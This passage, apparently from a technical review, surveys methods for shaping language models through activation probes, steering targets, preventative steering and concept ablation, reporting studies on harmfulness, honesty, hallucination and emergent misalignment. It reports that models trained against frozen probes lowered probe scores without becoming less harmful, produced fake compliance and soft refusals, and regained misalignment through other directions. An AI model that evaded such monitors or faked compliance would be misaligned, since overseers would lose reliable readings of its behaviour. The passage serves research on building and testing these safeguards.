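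Updating or refitting the probe made the answers far less harmful. Scores for the same checkpoint on the same 40 requests differed by up to 0.16 between two of the paper's evaluations, so the table cannot show whether updating or refitting is better. The gap between frozen and refitted probes is much larger than 0.16 in every column. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compared the same three treatments and reports the same pattern.

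The models lost little ability, partly because of how the researchers chose the checkpoints. Instruction following declined most. With the continuously updated linear probe, it fell from 0.45 to 0.39 on Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.51 on Llama. Libon and colleagues also compared probe training with DPO on Mistral, using the same pairs of safe and unsafe answers for both. Probe training balanced safety and ability better than DPO when there were few pairs, and about as well with 5,000.

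### What the models wrote instead

At the chosen checkpoints, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the responses from models trained with updated probes. Some responses were soft refusals, which reinterpret the request as something harmless. One answered a request about a bomb with a dessert recipe. Others only looked like compliance, such as a script supposedly for hijacking a computer to mine cryptocurrency that did little more than set a few variables. The models also produced a lot of broken text, particularly Mistral. When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, one model introduced the strategy and then counted upwards from 1.

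Broken text is useless to an attacker, so it gets a harm score near zero. Mistral's 0.01 therefore partly reflects how often it wrote unusable text. A penalty on p(h) discourages certain activations but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In these experiments, nothing in the loss favoured a clear refusal over a page of numbers, because the KL penalty covered only benign prompts.

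The same method worked more cleanly for honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B against continuously updated probes for dishonesty at 16 layers, using cases in which a prompt had told a model to deceive. They then tested it on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with linear probes, 70% with non-linear polytopes and 75% with linear polytopes. The test had only 100 items, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

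The honest replies were coherent and relevant. When asked for a forceful article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained one explained that the fossil evidence is overwhelming. One possible reason these results differ from those for harmfulness is that Qwen already gave the true answer when asked plainly, so training only had to make an existing behaviour more common. Llama, by contrast, had lost its usual way of declining.

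Two further tests on the Llama models show how the new safety training differs from ordinary refusal training. Removing the refusal direction from the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct raised its harm score from 0.09 to 0.76, but the same procedure changed the scores of the models trained with continuously updated probes by at most 0.07. Their safety evidently did not depend on that direction. However, further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harm score of the model trained with the continuously updated polytope from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama stayed at 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that this fine-tuning easily overrode the small LoRA adapter on a model that otherwise still had no refusals.

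### What fresh probes still detected

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes and found that these could still detect harmfulness. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 on the models trained with continuously updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, the new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99. In the dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" but scored the reply as a whole as benign. The new probes worked well at most layers, but less well at some later layers when the researchers had refitted the probe used in training from scratch at each update.

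These results are good news for monitoring, because training against one probe did not prevent a new one from working. But fresh probes did equally well on the models trained against frozen probes (AUC 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama for the linear version), and those models were still harmful. A fresh probe's AUC therefore does not show which method reduced harmful behaviour.

Studies without a probe penalty support the same conclusion. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 of which became at least 10 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests. Models can also represent the difference between harmful and benign prompts without safety training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes separated the two with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94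 in base models and 0.95 to 0.98 in their aligned versions. A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84.

### Penalising features chosen for their effects

A penalty can also target directions that researchers have already shown to affect behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used such a penalty against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated settings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice and wanted it to learn this behaviour without becoming harmful or deceptive elsewhere.

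The researchers searched the features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20, each of which has its own direction. They first compared the original model with one that ordinary fine-tuning had misaligned, and kept the 500 features whose average activity had changed most, half of which had increased and half decreased. They then steered both models with these features. A feature was a good candidate if steering with it in one direction made the original model misbehave and steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned model behave better. Finally, they ranked the candidates, allowing at most 10% incoherent replies, and kept 20 features.

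For a feature that increases with misalignment, the penalty is

λ·max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. For features that decrease with misalignment, the difference is reversed. Unlike the penalty on p(h), this one starts at zero and stays there unless fine-tuning moves a feature in the bad direction. It has to prevent a change, whereas Libon and colleagues needed to cause one.

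After ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of replies to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. A penalty weight of 1,000 cut this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A weight of 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of replies were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 cut it to 3% and kept coherence close to normal. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. The same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the training data contained bad advice on health, law, careers and other subjects.

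The benefit depended heavily on which features were penalised. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, gave only part of the benefit. This fits the earlier distinction between readable and steerable concepts, because many features change with misalignment without contributing to it.

But misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations: the features' meaning had changed, the later layers had learned to compensate for the penalty, or the misalignment now depended on other directions at layer 20.

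They tested the second explanation by freezing the later layers, and misalignment returned anyway. They then took a model in which it had returned and, as the model generated each token, replaced its layer-20 activations with the original model's. The misalignment disappeared, so it must have passed through layer 20 despite the penalty. A new search of that layer found other features that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower in longer training. These results favour the third explanation. The evidence against the first is weaker. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations accurately, but this does not prove that each feature kept its meaning.

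### Whether refitting repairs the objective

Refitting fixes the simplest failure. In the example with the two groups, changing b from 0 to 5 after the shift restores every score to its original value, so the shift no longer lowers the penalty. To keep the penalty low against a probe that is always up to date, the model must either write less harmful text or stop representing the difference between harmful and benign text in a way the probe can detect. Libon and colleagues always refitted their probes on the same labelled answers, run through the current model, so the second change would have lowered the AUC. The AUC hardly changed and the answers became less harmful, which is good evidence that the model learned to write less harmful text.

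A refitted probe can still rely on a feature that is only correlated with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept alone would separate the examples perfectly. This is because standard training favours a wide margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples, and using the correlated feature can widen it.

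For example, suppose each example is a pair of numbers, the first giving the strength of the concept and the second the strength of a correlate. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that reads only the concept has a margin of 1, while the probe with the widest margin, (0.71, 0.71), has a margin of 1.41. Both classify every example correctly. The widest-margin probe points 45 degrees away from the concept, so if it is penalised, reducing the correlate lowers the loss just as much as reducing the concept.

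If the model then drops the correlate, a refitted probe relies more on what is left, and the penalty moves closer to the concept. This makes the shortcut harder, but there may be many correlates to go through. Kumar and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training a classifier jointly with an opposing probe can fail to remove a concept. The probe can be reduced to guessing while the classifier still uses the concept, because using it widens the classifier's margin. Their result is about classifiers on top of a fixed encoder. They aimed to erase a concept from the representation, whereas Libon and colleagues wanted to change what a model writes and left the concept readable.

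By the end of training, the updated and refitted probes in that study had also turned by up to about 90 degrees. This probably overstates how far the concept itself had moved, since the ten toxicity probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted to one unchanged model were already about 76 degrees apart on average. Still, a designer who had tested steering with the first direction would know little about the direction the penalty was using 50 steps later.

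How well refitting works probably depends on how much the shortcut disrupts the model. A uniform shift disrupts almost nothing. Hiding the difference between harmful and benign text is harder when the model needs that difference to write a sensible answer, and over a short run it may be easier to change the answer. More training gives the model more time to find a harder shortcut. In *BLOCK-EM*, the penalty worked for one pass through the data, about 92 steps, before misalignment began to return. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but Libon and colleagues used only 50 steps for harmfulness, so it is unclear whether their results would survive stronger optimisation.

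## Training the weights to reproduce a steered state

Training on a steered state gives the model specific activations to reproduce, whereas a penalty on a direction doesn't specify what the model should do instead. A frozen copy of the model runs with steering, and the trained model learns to match its activations without steering. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe this as amortised steering, because one round of training replaces an intervention that would otherwise run every time someone uses the model.

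### A target with an end point

In its simplest form, the loss is

‖h_θ(x) − (h₀(x) + αv)‖²

Here h_θ(x) is the activation of the model in training on a text x, h₀(x) is the frozen original's, and v has length 1. Write d = h_θ(x) − h₀(x) for the change that training has made so far. The loss then splits into two parts:

(v·d − α)² + ‖d⊥‖²

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to v. With α = 5, the loss starts at 25 and reaches zero when the activation has moved exactly 5 units along v. Moving 10 units brings it back to 25, whereas a reward that grows with v·h would keep rising. The ‖d⊥‖² part discourages every other change at that layer, at least on the training texts.

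Training the weights to match the steered state exactly also reproduces the steering vector's side effect. In the earlier example of two directions with a cosine of 0.3, moving slightly off the vector's direction avoided changing the neighbouring concept. The target loss is 2.47 for that move and zero for moving straight along the vector, so training favours the straight move, which changes both concepts.

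If every text has the same target shift, the model can also minimize the loss by learning to add αv on every input, which has the same effect as applying ordinary steering permanently. For the model to learn when a behaviour is appropriate, the target shifts have to differ between texts.

### Earlier methods

An early method of this kind is LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), which Zou and colleagues proposed in *Representation Engineering* (2023). The frozen model processes each text twice, once with an instruction to show the concept and once with an instruction to show its opposite. The difference between the two activations gives a vector v(x), and a LoRA adapter learns to minimise

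‖h_θ(x) − (h₀(x) + αv(x))‖

on the text without either instruction. The direction can also come from many texts at once. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes taking the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most.

Two later safety methods gave up the target for harmful text and only pushed the activations away from where they had been. Representation rerouting, better known as circuit breakers, comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It combines two terms:

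- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h_θ(x), h₀(x)))
- on ordinary text, ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖

The cosine term reaches zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, and any perpendicular activation satisfies it. Because cosine ignores length, nothing controls the new activation's length, which the paper reports often increased dramatically. The ordinary text included refusals, and leaving them out made the model more robust but less capable. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later found that the original tests may have overestimated the method's robustness.

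*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) also trains a LoRA adapter to keep activations on safe text in place and to move those on unsafe text away. Its two main terms have the form

‖h_θ(safe) − h₀(safe)‖ − λ‖h_θ(unsafe) − h₀(unsafe)‖

The loss term for unsafe text has no minimum, because moving the activations further always lowers it. It also doesn't specify where the activations should go, and the method needs another component to make the model refuse consistently instead of writing random text.

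### CASAL

The most fully developed example of training towards a steered target is CASAL (contrastive activation steering for amortized learning). Yang and colleagues designed it to make a model answer the questions it can and admit when it doesn't know the answer. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They first tested what the model knew by having it answer each question 10 times. They labelled a question "known" if at least 7 answers were correct and "unknown" if at least 7 were wrong, and dropped the rest. In PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and works, this gave 3,565 known questions and 9,931 unknown ones.

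Next they built the targets. They recorded the activation at layer 16, of 32, on the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. With v now standing for the unknown average minus the known average, the targets were

- h₀ + 4v for unknown questions
- h₀ − 4v for known questions

At a strength of 4, the two groups' targets are on average nine times as far apart as the original activations. Yang and colleagues steered at each candidate layer and chose the one that reduced false answers most while preserving correct ones.

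Finally, they trained part of layer 16. The layer's feed-forward network uses one set of weights to expand the activation into 14,336 intermediate values and another, the down-projection, to turn these back into an activation. Training either set worked about as well as training both. The down-projection has about 59 million weights, under 1% of the model. The loss was the squared distance to the target, averaged within each group and then summed across groups, with no term for the text the model writes.

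Because the loss is computed at layer 16, training needs only the stored input to that layer and does not run the other 31. Those layers stay frozen, so the later ones cannot learn to cancel the change, as they could under the penalties in the previous section. A training run took two to five minutes on one processor.

The table shows results on questions not used in training. For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the researchers trained on questions paired with Wikipedia pages and tested on questions paired with other web pages.

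| | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on unknown questions | 50.7% | 32.4% | 74.4% | 23.4% |
| Refusal on known questions | 7.9% | 11.7% | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| Accuracy on known questions | 95.8% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 84.3% |

Hallucination fell a lot, but the model also lost 6 to 7 points of accuracy on questions it had been able to answer. In another of the paper's comparisons, the loss on TriviaQA was only half a point. Ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement-learning method gave similar results on these tests, with hallucination rates of 33% to 35% on TriviaQA and 24% to 25% on PopQA. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning barely changed.

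The measure of hallucination is crude because an answer to an unknown question counts as a hallucination unless it contains a phrase such as "do not have information". An answer that contains such a phrase counts as a successful abstention even if it also includes false information. For example, when asked for the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, one trained model wrote that it did not have information on him, then described a Duke of Nemours with the wrong dates.

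CASAL's clearer advantage is efficiency. With 640 training examples, it matched what the other methods achieved with 12,800. Yang and colleagues also estimate that it uses about a thirtieth as much computation per token as LoRA training. That estimate covers only the last stage and leaves out sampling 10 answers per question to produce the labels, which the other methods also needed.

CASAL also transferred better to a different dataset. After training on TriviaQA, the model hallucinated on 11.7% of unknown questions in EntityQA, which covers songs, films, cities and sports players, and answered 95.8% of known ones correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 23.1% and 80.8%, and reinforcement learning gave 12.8% and 85.2%. The size of CASAL's reduction in hallucination is unclear because the starting figures listed for EntityQA are identical to those for TriviaQA. In a model that takes images, CASAL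 reduced hallucination on questions about pictures of food from 72% to 33%, but refusal on known questions rose from 14% to 25%.

### What the trained layer contains

A short calculation shows what CASAL teaches the down-projection. Let m be the layer's intermediate values and ΔW the change in the weights. Training wants ΔW·m to equal 4v on unknown questions and −4v on known ones. The least-squares solution is

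ΔW = 4v·kᵀ

so the layer adds 4(k·m)v to the activation, where k·m is the best linear prediction of a label that is +1 for unknown and −1 for known. In other words, the new weights contain a linear probe, k, and a steering vector, v, and the probe's reading sets the strength and sign of the push. The benefit over plain steering comes from the probe. If k fails on a new kind of question, the layer pushes the wrong way or not at all. The loss also covers only the last token of each question, while the new weights act on every token, including those in the answer.

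*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes changes of this form without training. It adds λv̂k̂ᵀ to the output weights W of each attention head or feed-forward neuron, where k̂ points along Wᵀv and v̂ along v. This strengthens or weakens whatever the component already contributes along v. Components whose average output has little alignment with v, positive or negative, get λ = 0, so they don't change.

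Some steering operations can be written into the weights without approximation. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows that replacing W with W − vvᵀW ablates v from a component's output exactly, though this does not guarantee that the edit survives later fine-tuning. A bias term could hold a constant added vector, so the paper's statement that weights cannot absorb one is true only of a weight matrix alone. *WAQS* (2026) folds a push that varies with the input into the model's parameters. It steers along the gradient of a quadratic probe, and this gradient is a linear function of the activation plus a constant.

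Changing a model's weights can generally reproduce an activation shift only in part. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to a feed-forward network's weights have nearly the same effect as small shifts in its activations, but that the two can express different functions. Changing the feed-forward weights alters only what the layer adds to the residual stream, whereas a shift computed from the layer's output acts on the layer's input and that addition together. CASAL, for example, can use only the information in the intermediate values about whether the model knows the answer to a question.

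### Matching the steered copy's words

The target can also be the steered copy's next-token probabilities. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) used this target in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* to improve mathematical reasoning. For each of five models, they collected four attempts at each of 512 problems. The direction was the difference in average activations between the attempts that reached the right answer within a length limit and all the others.

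During training, the student writes a solution without steering. The steered copy then processes the same text and assigns probabilities to each next token, and the student learns to match them. The loss is a KL divergence from the steered copy to the student, with a cap on how much any single vocabulary entry can contribute.

The training signal from a single fixed vector varied with context. Where the student was expressing uncertainty, the steered copy's probabilities pushed it away from "probably" and "perhaps" and towards "wait" and "Actually". In final answers, they pushed it towards "Therefore" and "Thus".

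*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to refusal. Adding the refusal direction at every token produced a copy of the model that refused harmful and harmless requests alike. To keep the student trained to imitate it from learning to refuse everything, the researchers used only 100 harmful prompts. They also restricted the loss to the 50 tokens whose probabilities the steering raised most consistently.

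On Qwen2.5 7B, the average rate of harmful answers over seven benchmarks fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average general ability score went from 68.9 to 69.2. The score for following ordinary instructions, which would fall sharply if the student refused them, dropped only from 96.0 to 94.0. But on Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful answers barely changed (3.8% to 3.5%).

Steering the copy can also correct a flaw in its teaching. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) gives the copy a reference solution that the student does not see, and steers the copy away from citing that solution and toward reconsidering its reasoning.

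### What the weights inherit

If the later layers were frozen and the trained model reproduced the steered activations exactly at every token, its output would be the same as the steered model's. It would also have the same failures, including those caused by unreliable vectors, which steer the model the wrong way on many prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* notes that one fixed steering strength often works poorly across varied inputs, and training builds one such strength into the weights.

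Three of these studies compare their models directly with run-time steering, and all three found that changing the weights had fewer side effects. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, both methods reduced hallucination, but steering at layer 30 cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10%, while CASAL at the middle layers kept it at roughly 70% to 80% or more. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because steering did its worst damage at late layers and CASAL uses layer 16. CASAL also learned from labels which way to push each question, information that a single fixed vector lacks.

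Sun and colleagues compared their edits with steering at settings that preserved general performance equally well. The edits outperformed the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness, and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. They edited their models rather than training them, but the result supports the same explanation, that a push limited to relevant components and inputs does less damage than a uniform one.

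Lu and colleagues found the largest difference. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems. Run-time steering used the same layer and strength as the steered copy that taught the student.

| Model | Original | Steered at run time | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 25.6% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4% | 13.8% | 44.0% |
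| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 62.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 65.3% |

So a vector that ruins a model's reasoning when applied throughout a solution can still be used to train a better model. This is probably because a model steered throughout continues from its own steered text, so errors can build up over thousands of tokens. In training, the unsteered student writes the text, and the steered copy only scores the next token. The same steering helped the first model finish partly written solutions from attempts that had failed or run too long, raising its success rate from 26.6% to 66.0%. Lu and colleagues chose the steering strength by this success rate, so weaker steering might have done less harm in full solutions.

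The student's performance still depended on the quality of the direction. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with a random, shuffled or reversed one, accuracy declined as training went on. A direction computed from correct and incorrect attempts of similar length improved accuracy briefly, then reduced it below the original model's. Limiting where the steering applies can remove side effects, but the loss can't correct a vector that represents the wrong thing.

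A vector that works may also produce a state that the model never enters by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, then restored the behaviour by steering. The vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the typical natural difference in activations between the original and shuffled prompts in a Llama model, and 77 times as long in a Qwen model. Vectors of the natural length had little effect.

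Shih and colleagues tested only two cases, which they chose because steering worked well in them. Still, their result suggests that a loss on activations can train a model to enter an unnatural state, where existing probes may be unreliable. Matching the steered copy's probabilities doesn't require the student to reproduce the steered activations, so it can learn to write the same words from more ordinary ones.

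## Steering or ablating a direction while the model trains

In the methods above, the model trained without steering on targets from a steered copy. A designer can also steer the model during training, keep the ordinary loss, and remove the steering at the end. Training then makes the weight changes that reduce the loss while the steering is in place, and these can have the opposite effect to the vector. For example, adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can leave the model with less of that trait.

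### Why supplying a trait can keep it out of the weights

Suppose the training data express a trait, and a model that starts with a reading of 0 along the trait's direction fits the data best at a reading of d. Let r be the reading that the weights produce and ε the amount that the designer adds. As a rough model, the loss is

(r + ε − d)²

which is lowest at r = d − ε. Take d = 5. Without steering, training raises r to 5. With ε = 5, the loss is already zero at r = 0, so the weights have no reason to change along the direction, and removing the vector leaves a model without the trait.

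Adding a penalty of r² instead changes the loss to (r − 5)² + r², and r settles at 2.5, where the model neither fits the data nor satisfies the penalty. The model could do better on both by expressing the trait along another direction, as happened in the longer *BLOCK-EM* runs. Steering with ε = 5 doesn't create this conflict between the data and a penalty. It also doesn't reward low readings, so the model can't reduce its loss by shifting all its readings down, which is how models satisfied frozen probes.

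This holds only while ε is at most d. With ε = 8, the loss is lowest at r = −3, so training does push the reading down. In practice, the strengths that work best are often in this range.

### Preventative steering

The technique, called preventative steering, comes from a 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. To find a persona vector, researchers have the model answer questions twice, first with a system prompt that tells it to show the trait and then with a neutral one. They keep the questions where only the first answer shows the trait, and take the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of answers.

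*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) applied the method to teaching a model new facts. A true fact from after a model's training data resembles an invented one in that the model would have produced neither, so training on new facts could also teach it to hallucinate. Training Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 recent facts, each rephrased as 20 short conversations, raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more.

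Steering the finished model against hallucination brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Adding the hallucination vector during training reduced hallucination as much, with 79% accuracy, and preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model still got 21% of the new facts wrong instead of 7%, though Chen and Arditi call the side effects minor.

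They also trained on medical answers that didn't encourage any bad trait. Preventative steering lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their modest starting levels to about zero. The simple formula predicts this. Fitting these data requires no more of the trait than the model already has, so training changes the weights to offset what steering adds.

To examine the mechanism more closely, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 4,681 malicious answers while adding the vector for an "evil" persona at layer 20. They then rated how evil the trained model's answers to new questions were, from 0 to 100. The score was 92 without steering, 63 at a steering strength of ε = 1, 33 at ε = 2 and 3 at ε = 9.

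If the vector only supplied what the data call for, adding it should lower the loss on those data. Before training, it did so only up to about ε = 1, with the lowest loss at 0.75. At ε = 2 the loss was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without the vector, yet training at this strength protected the model much better than at ε = 1. The effective strengths therefore overshoot. The chain rule shows what follows:

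dL/dε = Σ v·(∂L/∂h)

The sum runs over all tokens. The left side is the change in loss as the steering gets stronger, and the right side is the total gradient along v. Once stronger steering would raise the loss, gradient descent pushes the activations against v. After training at ε = 2, the model's activations along v, measured without the steering vector, are 7.0 lower than the original model's. After ordinary fine-tuning, they are 5.7 higher than the original model's.

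So at these strengths training does favour a low reading, much as a penalty would. The behaviour changes too, possibly because the later layers have little to compensate for during preventative steering. Under a penalty, they train on the lowered activations and can learn to compensate for them. In preventative steering, the vector cancels the lowering throughout training. The later layers receive the lowered activations only after the designer removes the vector, and the shift then works like steering against the trait.

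Grant and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would do. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%. They also changed the gradient directly, without steering, during one pass through the data:

- Forcing the gradient along v to push against the trait cut the evil score from 90 to 0.5.
- Forcing it to push towards the trait, on harmless data, raised the score from 0 to 98, though forcing it this way on the malicious data badly damaged coherence.
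- Removing the gradient along v left the score at 90.

The last result means that a model can learn the trait without any direct push along v. Removing the gradient's component along v during preventative steering weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it (the score rose from 24 to 43), so the push against v explains only part of the protection.

The protection can also keep the model from learning things it should. In another test, the malicious answers were all in capital letters, a harmless habit. The model wrote 99% of its text in capitals after ordinary training and 51% after training with ε = 2. Strengths of 3 or more blocked nearly all of the evil behavior but blocked the capitals too.

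Steering hardly reduced some traits. With hallucinated answers as training data, steering at ε = 2 lowered the hallucination score only from 99 to 86. On Qwen3 4B, steering at ε = 3 lowered it only from 99.2 to 98.5, though the same strength cut pirate speech from 95 to 3. Chen and Arditi had eliminated the extra hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B, possibly because they steered at every layer instead of one, or because they trained on new facts instead of hallucinations.

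*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest independent comparison. In each of its nine set-ups, the training data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice that leads to wider misalignment. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting were among the better existing methods. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards.

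Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with a small LoRA adapter. They train the adapter on the unwanted trait, freeze it, attach it during the main training, and then discard it. A version that learns when to apply the adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. However, the confidence intervals are wide because there were only nine set-ups.

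Three of the set-ups used unwanted traits that a prompt could not reliably elicit. Preventative steering worked for hate speech and for a cipher the model didn't know, but not for sycophancy in a base model. The cipher result doesn't fit the simple account well, because a vector taken from a model that can't write in cipher is unlikely to supply that skill. The vector may have made the cipher harder to learn in some other way.

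### Side effects on refusal

Researchers who recommended preventative steering had mainly checked that it preserved general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also changed how models respond to harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on sycophantic data and, separately, on hallucinated answers, while adding the matching vector at one layer. The steering strength c ranged from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3 in steps of 0.25.

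They ran three safety tests at every strength. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that succeed, StrongREJECT scores how much help a model gives with forbidden requests, and XSTest's unsafe prompts show how often it complies in full. They also measured trait expression, coherence and MMLU accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised trait expression to between 89% and 100% in all six cases.

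| Vector and data | Model | Trait at c = 3 | HarmBench success, c = 0 | HarmBench success, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

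The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still showed the hallucination trait more than 96% of the time. StrongREJECT scores fell in the same way, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts levelled off at 25% to 30% on the smaller Qwen model and 37% to 43% on the larger one. On Llama, HarmBench success fell to a low of 14.5% at c = 2.25 and then rose again.

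The sycophancy vector suppressed its own trait better on two of the three models, and its effects on safety were smaller and less consistent, varying with both the model and the benchmark. On Llama, HarmBench success rose while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the smaller Qwen model, HarmBench success fell, StrongREJECT fell from 17% to 5%, and XSTest compliance rose slightly. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench success ended where it began, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

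The usual checks revealed none of this. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths.

Ordinary fine-tuning on hallucinated answers led to far higher HarmBench success than fine-tuning on sycophantic ones (61% against 8% on Llama), so the hallucination data probably eroded refusal. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted this erosion. A hallucination vector compares answers that invent something with answers that don't, and many of the latter may decline to answer. The vector could therefore overlap with a direction for answering whatever the user asks. If so, adding it during training would already make the model more willing to answer, and the weights would shift less away from refusal.

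The audit cannot confirm this, because it didn't test a random vector or measure the cosine between the hallucination vector and a refusal direction. It also didn't run the safety tests on the original models, so a HarmBench score of 4.4% might mean that steering preserved the original level of refusal or that it made the model refuse more. Each result comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval. That matters little for a fall from 72% to 4%, but differences of a few points in the sycophancy results may be noise. The researchers also chose the layers for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling from those used in the smaller one, without testing alternatives.

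### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Removing a direction during training can also keep a model from learning to use it. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, CAFT, meant for cases where the training data fit both a lesson the designer wants and one the designer doesn't, and no further data are available to separate the two.

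Candidate directions come from two sources. The first is the principal components of the differences between the original model's activations and those of a normally fine-tuned copy. The second is the features of a sparse autoencoder, ranked by several measures. A person then reads the texts on which each candidate is strongest and selects the candidates that represent an unwanted concept. All the texts come from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's replies to generic prompts, so the method needs no examples of the misbehaviour it is meant to prevent.

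The main training run starts again from the original model with the selected directions removed at certain layers:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the selected directions. The ablation removes the activation's components along these directions, so later layers receive nothing along them. The gradient loses the same components when it passes back through this operation, so training doesn't directly push earlier layers to write along these directions. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

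Casademunt and colleagues mainly tested for emergent misalignment in models trained to write insecure code. They wanted the models to learn to write the code without becoming misaligned, so they removed components that were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. When they used principal components, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code.

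CAFT reduced misalignment more than simply learning less would. Models trained on fewer examples of insecure code were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. Removing random components, or the top-ranked ones without inspecting them, also reduced misalignment less than removing components chosen by inspection.

Riché and colleagues object that in tests of this kind, where the wanted skill is narrow and the unwanted trait is broad, any method that limits generalisation will look good, even if it can't tell one trait from another. The comparison with fewer examples doesn't address this. In their nine set-ups, where wanted and unwanted traits both generalise, CAFT did worse on average than preventative steering. However, they used a language model to select the directions, and Casademunt and colleagues had found automated selection less reliable than selection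 by a person, so this result may understate what CAFT can do.

A second set of experiments used misleading cues that were present in every training example. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fit the grammar, but that pronoun also always matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In another, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn to ignore one of them. The wrong rule fits the training data as well as the right one does, so ordinary training doesn't favor the right one.

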